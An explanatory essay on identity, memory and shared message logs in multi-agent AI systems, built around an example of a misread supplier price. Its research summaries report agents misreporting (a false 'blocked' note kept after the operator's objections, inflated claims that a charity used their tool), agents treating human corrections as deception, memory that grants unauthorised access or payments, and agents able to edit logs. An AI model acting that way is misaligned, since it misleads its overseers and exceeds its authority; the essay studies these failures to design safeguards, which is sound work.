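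A valid credential doesn't show an outside party which weights are running, what the prompt contains or what the agent will do next. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the container and not the content. They mention a proposal to put a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the model's parameters into the identifier, so that any change to the model would invalidate the identifier. That would enforce AG2's rule with cryptography, though an unchanged model can still misread a table.

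Claims about skill are even weaker. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes an Agent Card listing its name, address and skills. The publisher can sign the card, but nobody else vouches for its contents. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a security firm's finding that a malicious agent could use its card to attract most of the work without breaking any authentication rule. The paper's own system lets one agent challenge another, when they make contact, to show evidence of its current context and workload. This could expose an agent that claims to be available when it is overloaded, but it does not check a price the agent gives in its next message.

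Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted it authority to act.

### The same name in a different role

An agent can also drift out of its role during a single conversation while its identifier and model stay the same. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents, mostly customers and sellers of hotel rooms, cars and supplies. Each agent had private instructions and goals. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel's and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

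This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of deal, and typically after seven or more turns. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 32.8%, and more reasoning effort didn't help. Reminding the agent that it represented only the customer reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and structured responses cut the rate to 9%. A language model classified the conversations and agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. The newest model in the test, GPT-5, had some of the lowest rates, so current models may do better.

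About 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. A counter like the one on AG2's résumé would have recorded them all as successes, including any with echoing.

### A scout that lies

Stable names might still help if agents noticed who had misled them. Anthropic tested this in August 2026. A listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't see. Four scouts, which are scripts rather than models, report to it. Each covers part of the world, and their areas overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody tells the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

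Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, including the liar's. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout as soon as contradictions with two others expose it. As the lying scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between the two policies.

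So some models can learn whom to distrust, at least within one short episode. But the setting makes this unusually easy. The honest scouts are always right, so one clear contradiction is strong evidence of dishonesty, whereas real agents make occasional honest mistakes. It matters even more that the scouts' reports overlap, because when two scouts disagree, the listener can't tell which is wrong until a third reports on the same route. In the warehouse, only the research agent had opened the PDF, so no colleague could contradict it, and the error would have stayed hidden however many messages the agent sent under the same name.

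Anthropic also doesn't report a version of the experiment with unnamed scouts. A listener could do fairly well by siding with the majority on each decision, without remembering who said what, so the experiment can't separate the value of names from the value of overlapping reports.

A second experiment shows the danger of the opposite habit, discounting whoever disagrees with the group. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The member with the unusual message was the one to believe, so discounting that message would have made things worse. A track record might help a reader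 tell whether a lone dissenter is lying or knows something the others don't. Anthropic remarks that agents currently arrive with "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them.

### Weighting agents by their record

Chu and colleagues gave agents that kind of memory and measured the effect. Six agents answered questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two passages of text. Two agents each got a useful passage and four each got a distractor, without being told which. After a first attempt, each agent went through three rounds of reading one other agent's answer and revising its own.

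A small statistical program chose whom each agent should read. It learned from a reward based on $s_t$, the score of the agent's answer after round $t$, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer:

$$r_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_t - s_{t-1}) + s_t\big].$$

If an agent's score rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after it reads a colleague's message, the colleague earns 0.7. If the score was already 0.8 and stays there, the colleague earns 0.4.

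After 40 questions, Chu and colleagues saved these records and gave the agents 40 new questions. Some groups kept the records under the right names, some started without records, and some got records shuffled between names. The same two agents still held the useful passages. With the right records, the share of choices in which agents consulted another holder of a useful passage was 4.9 percentage points higher for the model Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points higher for Gemma-4-31B.

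The answers did not detectably improve. On a 100-point scale, Qwen's final score changed by −1.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to +0.6) and Gemma's by +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0). Shuffling the names barely changed Qwen's score, though about a third of the shuffled records about the two useful agents still pointed to one of them.

Knowing whom to ask had little effect, partly because the colleague usually had no better answer and partly because the agent often kept its own. With Qwen, the share of consultations that offered an answer better than the agent's own rose only from 18.7% without the records to 20.9% with them. When the two answers differed, the agent adopted its colleague's 27.4% of the time without the records and 25.6% with them.

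Chu and colleagues also let the language model choose for itself after showing it its colleagues' records. This is the closest the study comes to an agent reading a résumé on AG2's network. On the first 40 questions, Qwen scored 25.2 when it chose for itself and 27.3 when the software chose at random. Gemma did slightly better than random, with 13.1 against 12.7.

In a further study with a smaller model, the useful passages moved to different agents while the records stayed the same, much like replacing a model under an old identifier. Agents with the old records scored 1.5 points lower than agents with no records. The main comparison, between changed and unchanged roles, was too uncertain to show whether the move caused the lower score.

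Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that models may overlook a record they have been given. They gave small models a history of five questions with the answers of two colleagues, one always right and the other always wrong, and trained the models to give correct final answers. They then reversed the roles for the test question, so a model that relied on the history should have followed the colleague who was now wrong. But when Qwen 2.5-3B could see the colleagues' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming. It had evidently judged the current answers and largely ignored the history. When both colleagues were wrong, it scored 48.7% on mathematics and 32.4% on programming.

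Zhou et al. then split the task into two steps. The model first reads only the history and writes a short profile of each colleague. It then receives the profiles, the new question and the new answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a small model that saw four colleagues' answers scored 70% with this method, up from 42.5% with ordinary training. The test had only 40 questions, so each is worth 2.5 points, and the experiments always included one strong colleague. The method also made models more vulnerable to changes in a colleague's reliability. Gemini 3 Flash lost more than 40% when the trusted colleague turned out to be wrong.

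Most of these methods need information about which agents were right in the past. Chu and colleagues used reference answers after every revision. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025), a stronger model judges the team's final answer, and the software divides the reward among the agents in proportion to their contributions. The resulting reputations depend on the judge, which could approve the warehouse report for the same reasons the review agent did. *Σ-Mem* (2026) keeps a separate record for each type of task and tracks relationships between agents, which should help with ten identities that share one model's tendencies.

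Even correct feedback accumulates slowly, and twenty checks per agent often won't show which of two agents to prefer. Suppose one agent misreads 5% of quotes and another 10%, and a person checks twenty quotes from each. The worse agent has a 39% chance of making at most one error, and the better agent has a 26% chance of making two or more.

A reader also has to decide how to act on a record. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), a study by a different group, uses 324 scenarios in which a model decides three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompts state the costs and the rules, so the best choice can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally all three times in 96.9% of scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5%. Several models overreacted to the evidence. After a partner succeeded, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a stricter contract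 that wasn't worth its price, and after a failure they bought an even stricter one. Sonnet tested in 29 of 32 scenarios where no test was worth its cost. An organisation that cares more about errors than money might accept that, but its agents will spend much of their budget on checking each other.

### When a name gets in the way

Labels can also distort judgement. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates in which each agent sees its own previous answer marked as its own and a colleague's marked as a peer's. When the two differ, the agent may switch or stay. Choi and colleagues subtract the share who stay from the share who switch, and model the difference as

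$$\Delta = \frac{(\text{belief in peer's answer} - \text{belief in own answer}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}})}{\text{total belief}},$$

where the weights $w$ depend only on the labels. If the labels have no influence, the second bracket is zero.

On MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen-32B switched to the peer's answer far more often than it kept its own, a difference of 0.608. With the labels removed, the difference was 0.024. Most models switched too often, though a few kept their own answers too often.

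All the agents in this test ran on the same model, so the labels gave no information about which agent was more likely to be right, and removing them lost nothing useful. A persistent name with a checked record could provide that information. A system could keep names in its log and hide them from agents during a debate. People could then trace every message, but the agents could not discount a source with a poor record.

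### Discounting and correcting

The main objection to the premise is that a genuine message can be wrong. If the research agent signs its message about the cooling unit, the signature proves that the agent's key signed those words and that nobody has changed them since. The signature would be just as valid if the price were 48,000. It might even do harm if a reader takes "verified sender" to mean "verified price". Attaching proof that a message's contents are correct is a separate measure.

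Defenders of persistent identities can reply that attribution makes two other things possible. One is discounting, where a reader trusts a source less after it has been wrong. The experiments give this limited support. Strong models can discount sources when reports overlap, and training or a separate step for reading the history helps weaker models. But Chu and colleagues found that choosing colleagues better didn't detectably improve the answers. Discounting also wouldn't have helped with the research agent's first misreading.

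The other is correction, where the case is stronger because nobody has to predict anything. Once someone compares the report with the PDF and finds the wrong price, they can use the identifier to find every other quote the same agent has read. If it has read thirty, they can recheck those instead of the company's whole archive. If the company changed the model halfway through and the system issued a new identifier, as AG2's rule requires, they can start with the quotes the faulty model read. They also need to check the notes the agent saved for later sessions.

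## Memory records that outlive a session

The third premise is that lasting memory preserves what an agent has learnt, whether that is a warning about the supplier's tables or the misread price itself.

### What agents store

Agents keep four main kinds of record. A raw action log holds every message, tool call and result in order. The research agent's log would include whatever its tools returned from the supplier's PDF, so a person could find the misreading there. Logs soon outgrow a model's context, so the agent or its software condenses them into a summary, such as "Research finished, equipment costs 84,000 euros". An agent writes personal notes for its own later sessions. A shared knowledge base holds entries that many agents read and often edit, so a wrong price there can reach agents that never exchanged messages with the research agent. AG2's résumés are a narrower kind of shared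 record, because the hub itself counts the completed tasks.

An agent or a separate model writes a memory entry by picking out what seems useful from a conversation. At the start of a later session, the software may load the whole memory file into the context or search for the few entries closest in meaning to the current task. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes systems that update memory by having a language model compare a new entry with the most similar old ones and decide whether to merge them. Entries that no longer hold also need to be deleted or marked as out of date. Otherwise, a search by meaning will return last year's price as readily as this year's, since the two entries are nearly identical.

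### Restoring a team from files

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run a team of a lead and several teammates, each with its own context. *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026) describes what happens when the session stops, such as when someone closes the terminal. The lead can resume its conversation, but the teammates are gone, along with the team's coordination state and anything a teammate had not saved. The lead may then send messages to teammates that no longer exist. The task list survives, for thirty days by default. Long sessions also lose detail, because the software replaces the conversation with a summary when the context fills up. This step, called compaction, can make an agent's role, current task and promises vague.

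Wang's remedy is to give each agent a folder, called a workstation, that no other agent may edit. It contains the agent's role, working notes, unfinished commitments and a checkpoint. The checkpoint combines a snapshot of the current state with a journal. The newest journal entry keeps the last few turns word for word, and older entries are shortened to summaries. If a teammate is about to go idle and hasn't saved for fifteen minutes, a script stops it and tells it to save.

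After a restart, one command reads the team's roster and starts a new agent for each name. Each agent's first instruction is to read its predecessor's folder. The lead counts a teammate as restored only after receiving a message from it in the current session, because an old file marked "active" would look the same whether or not the agent had started. Wang calls this reconstruction. A new research agent knows only what the old one wrote down and what it reads for itself.

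Messages between agents are also files. Each one names its sender and recipient and has a status that moves from OPEN to IN_PROGRESS to RESOLVED. Only the sender may archive a message. In an earlier version recipients could, but when there were several, each left it to the others. Sometimes a recipient archived a message before the sender had seen the result. The research agent's message about the quote would stay in the archive permanently, marked RESOLVED, but that status would mean only that the analysis agent had finished its budget.

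Wang presents the system as a design manual and reports no benchmarks or user studies, so it's unclear how often a restored team picks up where the old one stopped.

### How the doubt disappears

Suppose the research agent writes in its log, "The total looks like 84,000, but the scan is poor," then saves "Supplier's quote: 84,000 euros" at the end of the session. A month later, a new session loads the saved line and has no reason to open the PDF. It may copy the price into its own summary under the new date, which makes the figure look recent. If the price is wrong, an error that could have ended with the first session now enters every budget for this supplier.

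Kwon (2026, *Manufactured Confidence*) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. One conversation included a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion, and mem0 stored it as a statement that Alice's clearance was "admin". Both products turned the hedged remark into a flat fact every time, while a store that kept each remark word for word never did. Kwon also had agents decide on Alice's requests for access. Given the flat statement, all five models granted everything an administrator could have. When the statement included "probably", two Claude models granted no unauthorised requests and the other three granted fewer than they had with the flat statement.

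The original remark can be true and still mislead the agent later. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a session that the memory never recorded. The agent then granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Those figures come from only sixteen requests per product, in scenarios built by one independent researcher, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

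A larger study, *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), examined whether an agent's memory preserves the status a claim gets from its source. The researchers built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user made a claim directly, while in the other the same claim came from a source that didn't entitle the agent to act on it, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. They ran seven memory-writing methods on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some entries gave a claim more authority than its source justified, and the remaining combination saved none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the methods saved 26% of unauthorised claims and gave about two thirds of those too much authority.

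Personal assistants have a similar problem. In tests of two of them, *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that users had never accepted were recorded as confirmed. Permissions can also lose their limits. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to go ahead without checking during a clean-up. The agent notes that it should not ask for confirmation, and in a later session it sends a payment run of 1.2 million dollars to an unverified account.

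Wrong entries in memory tend to stay there. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted records in an agent's memory and found 80% of them still present at the end of the dialogue. When the agent answered wrongly, it cited the distorted record 97% of the time. Repeated rewriting can also damage a good memory. According to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in a set without any memory, but its accuracy fell sharply when it kept condensing its past attempts into notes. One possible reason, described in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), is that an agent infers a faulty rule, follows it in later work, and then finds support for the rule in the record of that work.

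### A blocker that wasn't there

*The Operator's Manual* (2026), an AI system's account of its own failures, gives an anecdotal example of such an error. The system admits to inventing facts on other occasions. The manual describes three agents that plan, build and review software and keep their notes in shared files. In one session, an agent ran an audio script without the program that normally loads its access key. The script failed, and the agent wrote that audio was "blocked", although audio worked throughout in normal use. A second note, about publishing, was not based on any test.

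About sixteen successive sessions read these notes over three days and planned around them, but none ran the scripts. The reviewing agent missed the error too, because it read the same files. The human operator caught it because he had heard the finished audio. He had to object three times before the agent looked in the folder where the files were.

### The AI Village

The AI Village has given outsiders a longer look at agents with memory. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, started it with four agents running two hours a day. It now has 27, from several companies, running eight hours a day. They share a group chat, have their own computers, email and documents, and work on goals such as raising money for charity. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is an account of the Village by an outside observer, Kozobarich. It is closer to field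 notes than to an experiment, so it can't establish how common each problem is.

Each agent starts a session with its memory file in its context. After 40 actions it decides what to add to the file, and when the file gets too long it writes a shorter version. Within a session, agents often catch their own mistakes by checking their action logs. After several rounds of summarising, a line such as "that issue has been resolved" may be all that remains of the record, and the agent accepts it as true.

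The agents write a great deal down, but they produce onboarding guides without pointing new agents to them and record lessons that they later have to learn again. They can now search the Village's history, but Kozobarich found that this hasn't made the history part of their everyday work. This is probably partly because the system loads the memory file automatically but not other documents. An agent has to suspect that another document exists before it will use an action to look for it, and an agent that has forgotten a lesson has nothing to prompt the search. Similarly, the three-agent system in *The Operator's Manual* never referenced 85% of its stored observations again.

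Consulting a record doesn't help much if the record is about the agents' own beliefs. In one episode, Village agents invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them it didn't exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. Their logs proved only that they had searched for a long time. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village that described this as a moment when the group trusted its own experience over official statements.

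Another error grew as the agents reused it. They had built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably an automatic one. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and made a note to mention it in future messages. By the end of the campaign they were claiming that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

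### False memories in a group

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can acquire a shared false memory. Psychologists call this the Mandela effect, after the many people who wrongly remember that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s (he died in 2013). The study used 4,838 multiple-choice questions and 13 models. Each model answered alone, then read a discussion in which other agents argued for a particular wrong answer, and answered again. In some runs the other agents all agreed with one another. In others they had five roles, including one that invented supporting details, one that spoke as an expert and one that pretended to be won over.

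To test memory, Xu and colleagues had the model summarise the discussion, then asked the question again in a new conversation with only the summary. The table gives results for groups without roles. The last two columns cover the questions a model had answered correctly alone and show the share it then got wrong.

| Model | Wrong when alone | Lost right after the discussion | Lost with only the summary |
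|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 40.3% | 34.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 44.6% | 61.7% | 85.1% |

This partly contradicts the idea that summaries make errors last. In 12 of the 13 models, the false answer had less influence after summarising, and in GPT-5 it almost disappeared. However, most of the models still lost a large share of their correct answers. As in the chain experiments, the questions had public answers, so a false private quote might last longer.

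Groups with roles misled most models more in the short term, but the published figures for their long-term effect conflict. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5 lost only 1.7% of its correct answers after summarising such a discussion, but also that it got 39.3% of all questions wrong in that condition, compared with 17.6% alone. Even if those errors included every question it had missed alone, it must have lost at least 26% of its correct answers. The figures for several other models have the same discrepancy, so those for groups without roles are safer to use.

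Two changes to the prompt helped. The first was an instruction to settle on an answer from the model's own knowledge before comparing it with the group's claims, and to justify any change. The second was an instruction to examine how the speakers were trying to persuade the model. When GPT-4o was given only the summary of a discussion without roles, it lost 36.5% of its correct answers with neither change, 15.9% with the first and 13.8% with the second.

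Further training also worked, but as Llama3.1-8B learned to resist false discussions, it also rejected true ones, losing 38.5% of its correct answers when the other agents were right. Adding examples in which the other agents gave good advice cut this loss to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most false claims. The countermeasures reduced the effect by 74% on average. The first prompt wouldn't help with the misread quote, because no model has its own knowledge of the price.

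### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Keeping the original beside the summary is among the best-supported practices. In *MemDoctor*'s tests, a distorted record raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, and by 10 points when other records or the original images still supported the right answer. Both figures come from a small number of cases.

*Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to the records of organisations. If a company adopts a policy in March, changes it in June and drops it in September, its archive holds three documents, and a memory system that overwrites old facts may lose the first two. Mem++ stores every document whole, with its date and, where known, its author, without using a language model. To answer a question, it retrieves the documents that match best, leaves out any dated after the period the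 question is about, and lets the answering model compare the versions.

On 73 questions about a fictional company with 443 documents, Mem++ scored 57.6 out of 100. The best competing memory system scored 44.5, and a model with the whole archive in its context scored 17.8. Document search, which also keeps the original text, scored 55.0, so most of the benefit probably comes from keeping that text. On questions about contradictions, document search did far better than Mem++, scoring 75.4 against 47.2. The experiment can't show whether recording authors helps, because the author field was empty for every system.

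The evidence on recording source and confidence is mixed. When Zhan and colleagues required models to save a particular claim, 55.8% of the unauthorised claims gained undue authority. This fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to preserve who had spoken and how certain the speaker was. In a separate test, software labelled each entry by source, and actions that the source didn't permit fell from 16.9% to zero, with no loss in ordinary tasks.

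Kwon, however, found that tagging a memory as unverified was unreliable. The tag cut wrong approvals from 77% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made no difference with GPT-4o mini. A firm instruction to distrust the memory stopped wrong approvals, but the agent then referred every request to someone else, even when its memory was correct. Zhan and colleagues' labels may have worked better because they marked whether a claim could justify an action, while Kwon's tag expressed only general doubt. Zhan and colleagues also used newer models, and for the final test they picked the one that had respected labels best. *Belief Memory* (2026) goes further by storing probabilities instead of single conclusions, so that one early guess doesn't become settled. It reports gains on two benchmarks.

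Expiry dates on memory records make sense for prices, but there seems to be little direct evidence for them. The agents in *The Operator's Manual* adopted them after confidently stating old prices, and nobody measured the result. An expired record should probably be rechecked before it is deleted. *StateWise* (2026) altered one memory record in each of 150 tasks. Agents scored 80.7% with the correct record and 45.3% with the record removed, only modestly better than with the wrong record left in place.

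Rechecking memory before use worked very well in Kwon's test. When the agent could look up Alice's clearance in an official directory, three models made every decision correctly, even with a false memory. That directory was always right, but real ones can contain errors. *The Operator's Manual* requires two agents to each test a claim before later sessions may rely on it, and reading the note doesn't count as a test. Software can also check entries as agents write them. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) trained models with a verifier that compares the memory before and after each edit, and reports fewer omissions, corruptions and inventions.

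### The same note, written badly and well

Here is how the research agent might save the misread quote:

> Cooling equipment: supplier charges 84,000 euros. Confirmed, use for budgets.

A better entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier's quote for cooling equipment appears to total 84,000 euros |
| Original | Quote PDF, page 2, saved in the project folder |
| Copied items | Unit 30,000; controls 18,000 |
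| Written by | Research agent, with its identifier and model version, 3 March 2026 |
| Confidence | Low: poor scan, total read once, no second reader |
| Use until | 2 April 2026, when the quote expires |
| Before use | Open the PDF and compare the total with the items |
| Status | Active; used in the warehouse budget of 4 March |

The second entry still has the wrong price, but the items it lists add up to 48,000, so a later agent could notice the conflict without opening the PDF and would know where to find the PDF to check. The entry is also about six times as long as the first, and an organisation that stores thousands of these will need software that retrieves the right one when an agent needs it.

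Whoever corrects the price should mark the old entry as replaced and link it to the new one. *MEMOIR* (2026) retires outdated facts reversibly in this way, so a mistaken correction can be undone. The mark has to be clear, because *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an outdated memory can sway an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one. The budget of 4 March also needs correcting, as does any note a later session derived from it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes repairing memory by following links from the faulty entry to everything built on it, which is possible only if the agents recorded those links.

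## The message bus as a shared, permanent record

The fourth premise is that a shared record makes claims visible and traceable. A message bus could have shown the research agent's message to the writing and review agents too, and kept a copy after their sessions ended. Its usefulness would have depended mostly on whether any agent reading the message could check the figure.

### How a message travels

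According to AG2's *Overview*, the central hub on an AG2 network also holds the official state of every conversation. Each agent connects to it through a small client that only sends and receives. Agents talk in channels, and every channel has its own log. AG2's *Envelopes & Events* lists ten fields for a message. The research agent's message might fill them like this:

| Field | Example | Who fills it in |
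|---|---|---|
| Message code | A unique string | Hub |
| Channel | Warehouse budget | Sender |
| Sender | The research agent's identifier | Sender |
| Audience | Empty, so everyone in the channel | Sender |
| Type | Text message | Sender |
| Content | "Equipment, supplier's quote: 84,000 euros" | Sender |
| In reply to | Empty | Sender |
| Priority | Normal | Sender |
| Time | 10:14 | Hub |
| Position | Eighth in the channel | Hub |

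It is eighth because the log also contains three invitations, three acceptances and a notice that the channel is open.

The sender supplies its own identifier, so the reliability of the name in the log depends on how carefully the hub checks agents when they connect. AG2 lets a team require a secret token to connect. If the hub accepts connections from other machines, the team must either set up real authentication or switch on an option to accept the risk of running without it.

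When the message arrives, the hub appends it to the channel's log, a text file with one line per message, before delivering copies. If the hub crashes between the two steps, the message is safe in the log and the agents receive it when they reconnect. If the hub crashes before the append, no agent receives the message and the sender has to try again. Because of this order, no agent can have acted on a bus message that is missing from the log. AG2 calls the file a write-ahead log, a term from databases, which use the same method.

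AG2 guarantees that each message is delivered at least once, even if connections drop. Systems with this guarantee sometimes deliver a message twice, because a connection can fail after the agent receives the message but before the hub receives confirmation.

The hub numbers the messages in each channel separately, in the order it accepts them. Within one channel, an investigator can therefore see that the price came before the budget, but ordering messages across channels requires comparing timestamps. The log's order can also mislead. If the research agent posts a correction while the analysis agent is already writing its budget, the log will show the correction before the wrong budget, as if the analysis agent had ignored the correction.

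The log also lets the hub recover after a crash. Let $s_k$ be the state of a channel after message $m_k$, such as whose turn it is to speak. The hub calculates it from the previous state and the new message alone:

$$s_k = f(s_{k-1}, m_k).$$

Because the state depends only on the log, replaying the log from the start always gives the same state. In AG2's example, the hub stops during a discussion between two agents, restarts, works out who should speak next, and continues the discussion in the same channel. This works only if the team stores the log on disk or in a database, because AG2 keeps it in memory by default, where it is lost when the hub stops. Replay also restores mistakes, so the price would still be 84,000 euros.

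### What AG2's logs leave out

The channel log contains what agents sent to one another. Its built-in entries cover text messages, task progress, the opening and closing of channels, and, for workflows, a combined entry that holds an agent's final text and its choice of who goes next. None of them is meant for the documents an agent read or the full prompt its model received. Unless the research agent copied the supplier's page into a message, an investigator would find the price in the log but not the table it came from.

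The log also doesn't show how much of it each agent read. AG2 can give an agent either the full transcript or a summary of older messages along with the latest ones. An analysis agent given the summary may never see a doubt that the research agent expressed twenty messages earlier, even though the log contains it.

AG2 keeps a second log, the audit log, for events across the whole hub. It records when agents join or leave, when someone changes an agent's permissions or description, when channels open and close, and when tasks end. It also records broken expectations, such as an agent failing to reply in time. An investigator could use it to check whether the research agent had permission to post in the budget channel that morning. The log contains no message text, and software can detect a late reply much more easily than a wrong price.

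Readers should also treat labels in the log with some caution, because programmers can invent their own message types and the hub doesn't check them against a list. An agent could post a "quote.verified" message without opening the quote, and the hub would store and deliver it like any other.

The audit log records events after they happen. AG2 uses a separate component, called an arbiter, for prevention. The hub consults it before letting an agent join, open a channel or send a message. *LogAct* (2026) applies the write-ahead rule to actions as well as messages. An agent's proposed action goes into a shared log before anything carries it out, and safety checks can stop it at that point. *LogAct* reports that this adds little delay compared with the time the model and the actions already take. A proposed payment of 84,000 euros would at least be visible before the money left, though a checker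 without the quote would have no reason to stop it.

### Why agents shouldn't be able to edit the log

If the research agent notices its mistake at eleven o'clock and corrects its 10:14 message to 48,000 euros, the record will show a correct price followed by a budget that doesn't match, and an investigator would blame the analysis agent. With an append-only log, the research agent has to post the correction as a new message, so both prices stay visible.

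Agents can also damage a record while tidying it. An agent asked to shorten a log might leave out the doubts recorded in it, as the memory products in Kwon's tests did. In Wang's file-based system, messages sit in folders that agents themselves manage, so the history depends on the agents following the rules.

In AG2, the hub writes the log, which is better. But the log is an ordinary text file, and by default the hub and the agents run in the same process on one machine. An agent with a command-line tool, running under the same user account, could probably open the file and change a line. AG2 also supports running the hub on a separate machine, where agents couldn't edit the log this way.

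A further safeguard makes changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers both its own text and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, m_k).$$

If someone changes the eighth message, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person with control of the whole file could recalculate them all, so the operators need to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a place that person can't reach. Anyone can then compare the log with this copy to check whether somebody has changed, inserted or deleted an entry from before the copy was made. Engineers call such a log tamper-evident, because it reveals changes without preventing them. It doesn't protect against false messages that agents post in the normal way, because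 those get valid fingerprints too.

### Signed events in Buzz

The payments company Block released Buzz, a workspace for people and agents, on 21 July 2026. Block's *Introducing Buzz* (2026) describes it as a free, open-source program with channels, threads, direct messages, code repositories and automated workflows. It resembles office chat software, except that agents are members of the channels alongside people.

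Buzz uses Nostr, an open protocol in which every participant has a secret key and a public key. Participants sign a text with their secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. The signed text is called an event. A server called a relay accepts events and sends them to subscribers. According to Block, every message, reaction, workflow step, approval and code event in Buzz is a signed event in one log.

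Readers on AG2's network have to trust the hub to report correctly who sent a message, whereas readers in Buzz can check the signature themselves. Even a compromised Buzz server can't invent a message from the research agent without its key. The server could still withhold a message without invalidating the signatures on the others. OpenAgents' *Nostr for Agents* mentions that a client can publish the same event to several relays, which makes withholding harder.

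Agents often work with the login of the person who started them, so the log lists an employee as the author of something a program wrote. Block's *Buzz!* describes a system in which each agent has its own key and signs its own work, under a narrow authorisation signed by its owner. Block's rule is that "authorization does not erase authorship". In the warehouse example, the log would show that a manager allowed the research agent to read quotes and that the agent wrote 84,000. Both facts are useful because the company may want to change the agent's permissions as well as the price.

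Separate keys also make a leak easier to contain. If somebody steals the research agent's key, the company can revoke it without replacing the manager's. If the manager leaves and the company removes their account, the agent can't reconnect.

When a team switches models, AG2 issues a new identifier. In Buzz, the project keeps its identity, permissions and history, which Block presents as an advantage. A reader in Buzz would therefore need some other record of the switch before relying on an agent's past work.

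Code is a partial exception to the single log. Buzz stores repositories separately, and a code change takes effect when a pointer in that storage moves to the new version. The log event is only a notice of the change, so investigators should check the repository to see what the code contained.

Signatures, authorisations and logs each settle different questions about the research agent's message:

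| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did someone with the agent's key write these words? | The signature |
| Has anyone changed them since? | The signature or a hash chain |
| Has anyone deleted a message? | A hash chain with a fingerprint stored elsewhere |
| When did the message arrive? | The time added by the hub, if the hub is trustworthy |
| Had the owner allowed the agent to do this? | The signed authorisation |
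| Did the supplier quote 84,000 euros? | The PDF |

Block says its own teams find Buzz faster and more effective than other tools they have used, but it gives no measurements. It also says the product is at a very early stage, so there is no evidence yet on whether agents in Buzz spread fewer mistakes.

### Public channels, restricted channels and direct messages

Access to a shared record can be limited. Two of AG2's four channel types allow exactly two agents, one for free conversation and the other for a single question and answer, after which it closes. In the other two, larger groups either take turns or follow a fixed workflow. Teams can also set rules for which agents may contact each other. Within a large channel, a sender can address a message to particular members, and it won't appear in the others' transcripts.

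Hiding a message from other agents doesn't hide it from the log. AG2's *Envelope*, a page from an earlier version of the software, explains that the hub stores every message in full regardless of its audience, for auditing and debugging. A direct message can therefore be traceable without being open to objection from colleagues. For the misread quote, the choice of channel would have these effects:

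| Channel | Who reads the price | Who might catch the error | Who might reuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Every agent in the company | Anyone with the quote or a similar one | Any agent that needs a price for cooling equipment |
| Restricted | The four agents on the budget, and perhaps purchasing | Purchasing, if it has the quote | The same few agents |
| Direct message | The analysis agent | Only the analysis agent, which lacks the PDF | The analysis agent, and everyone who uses its budget |

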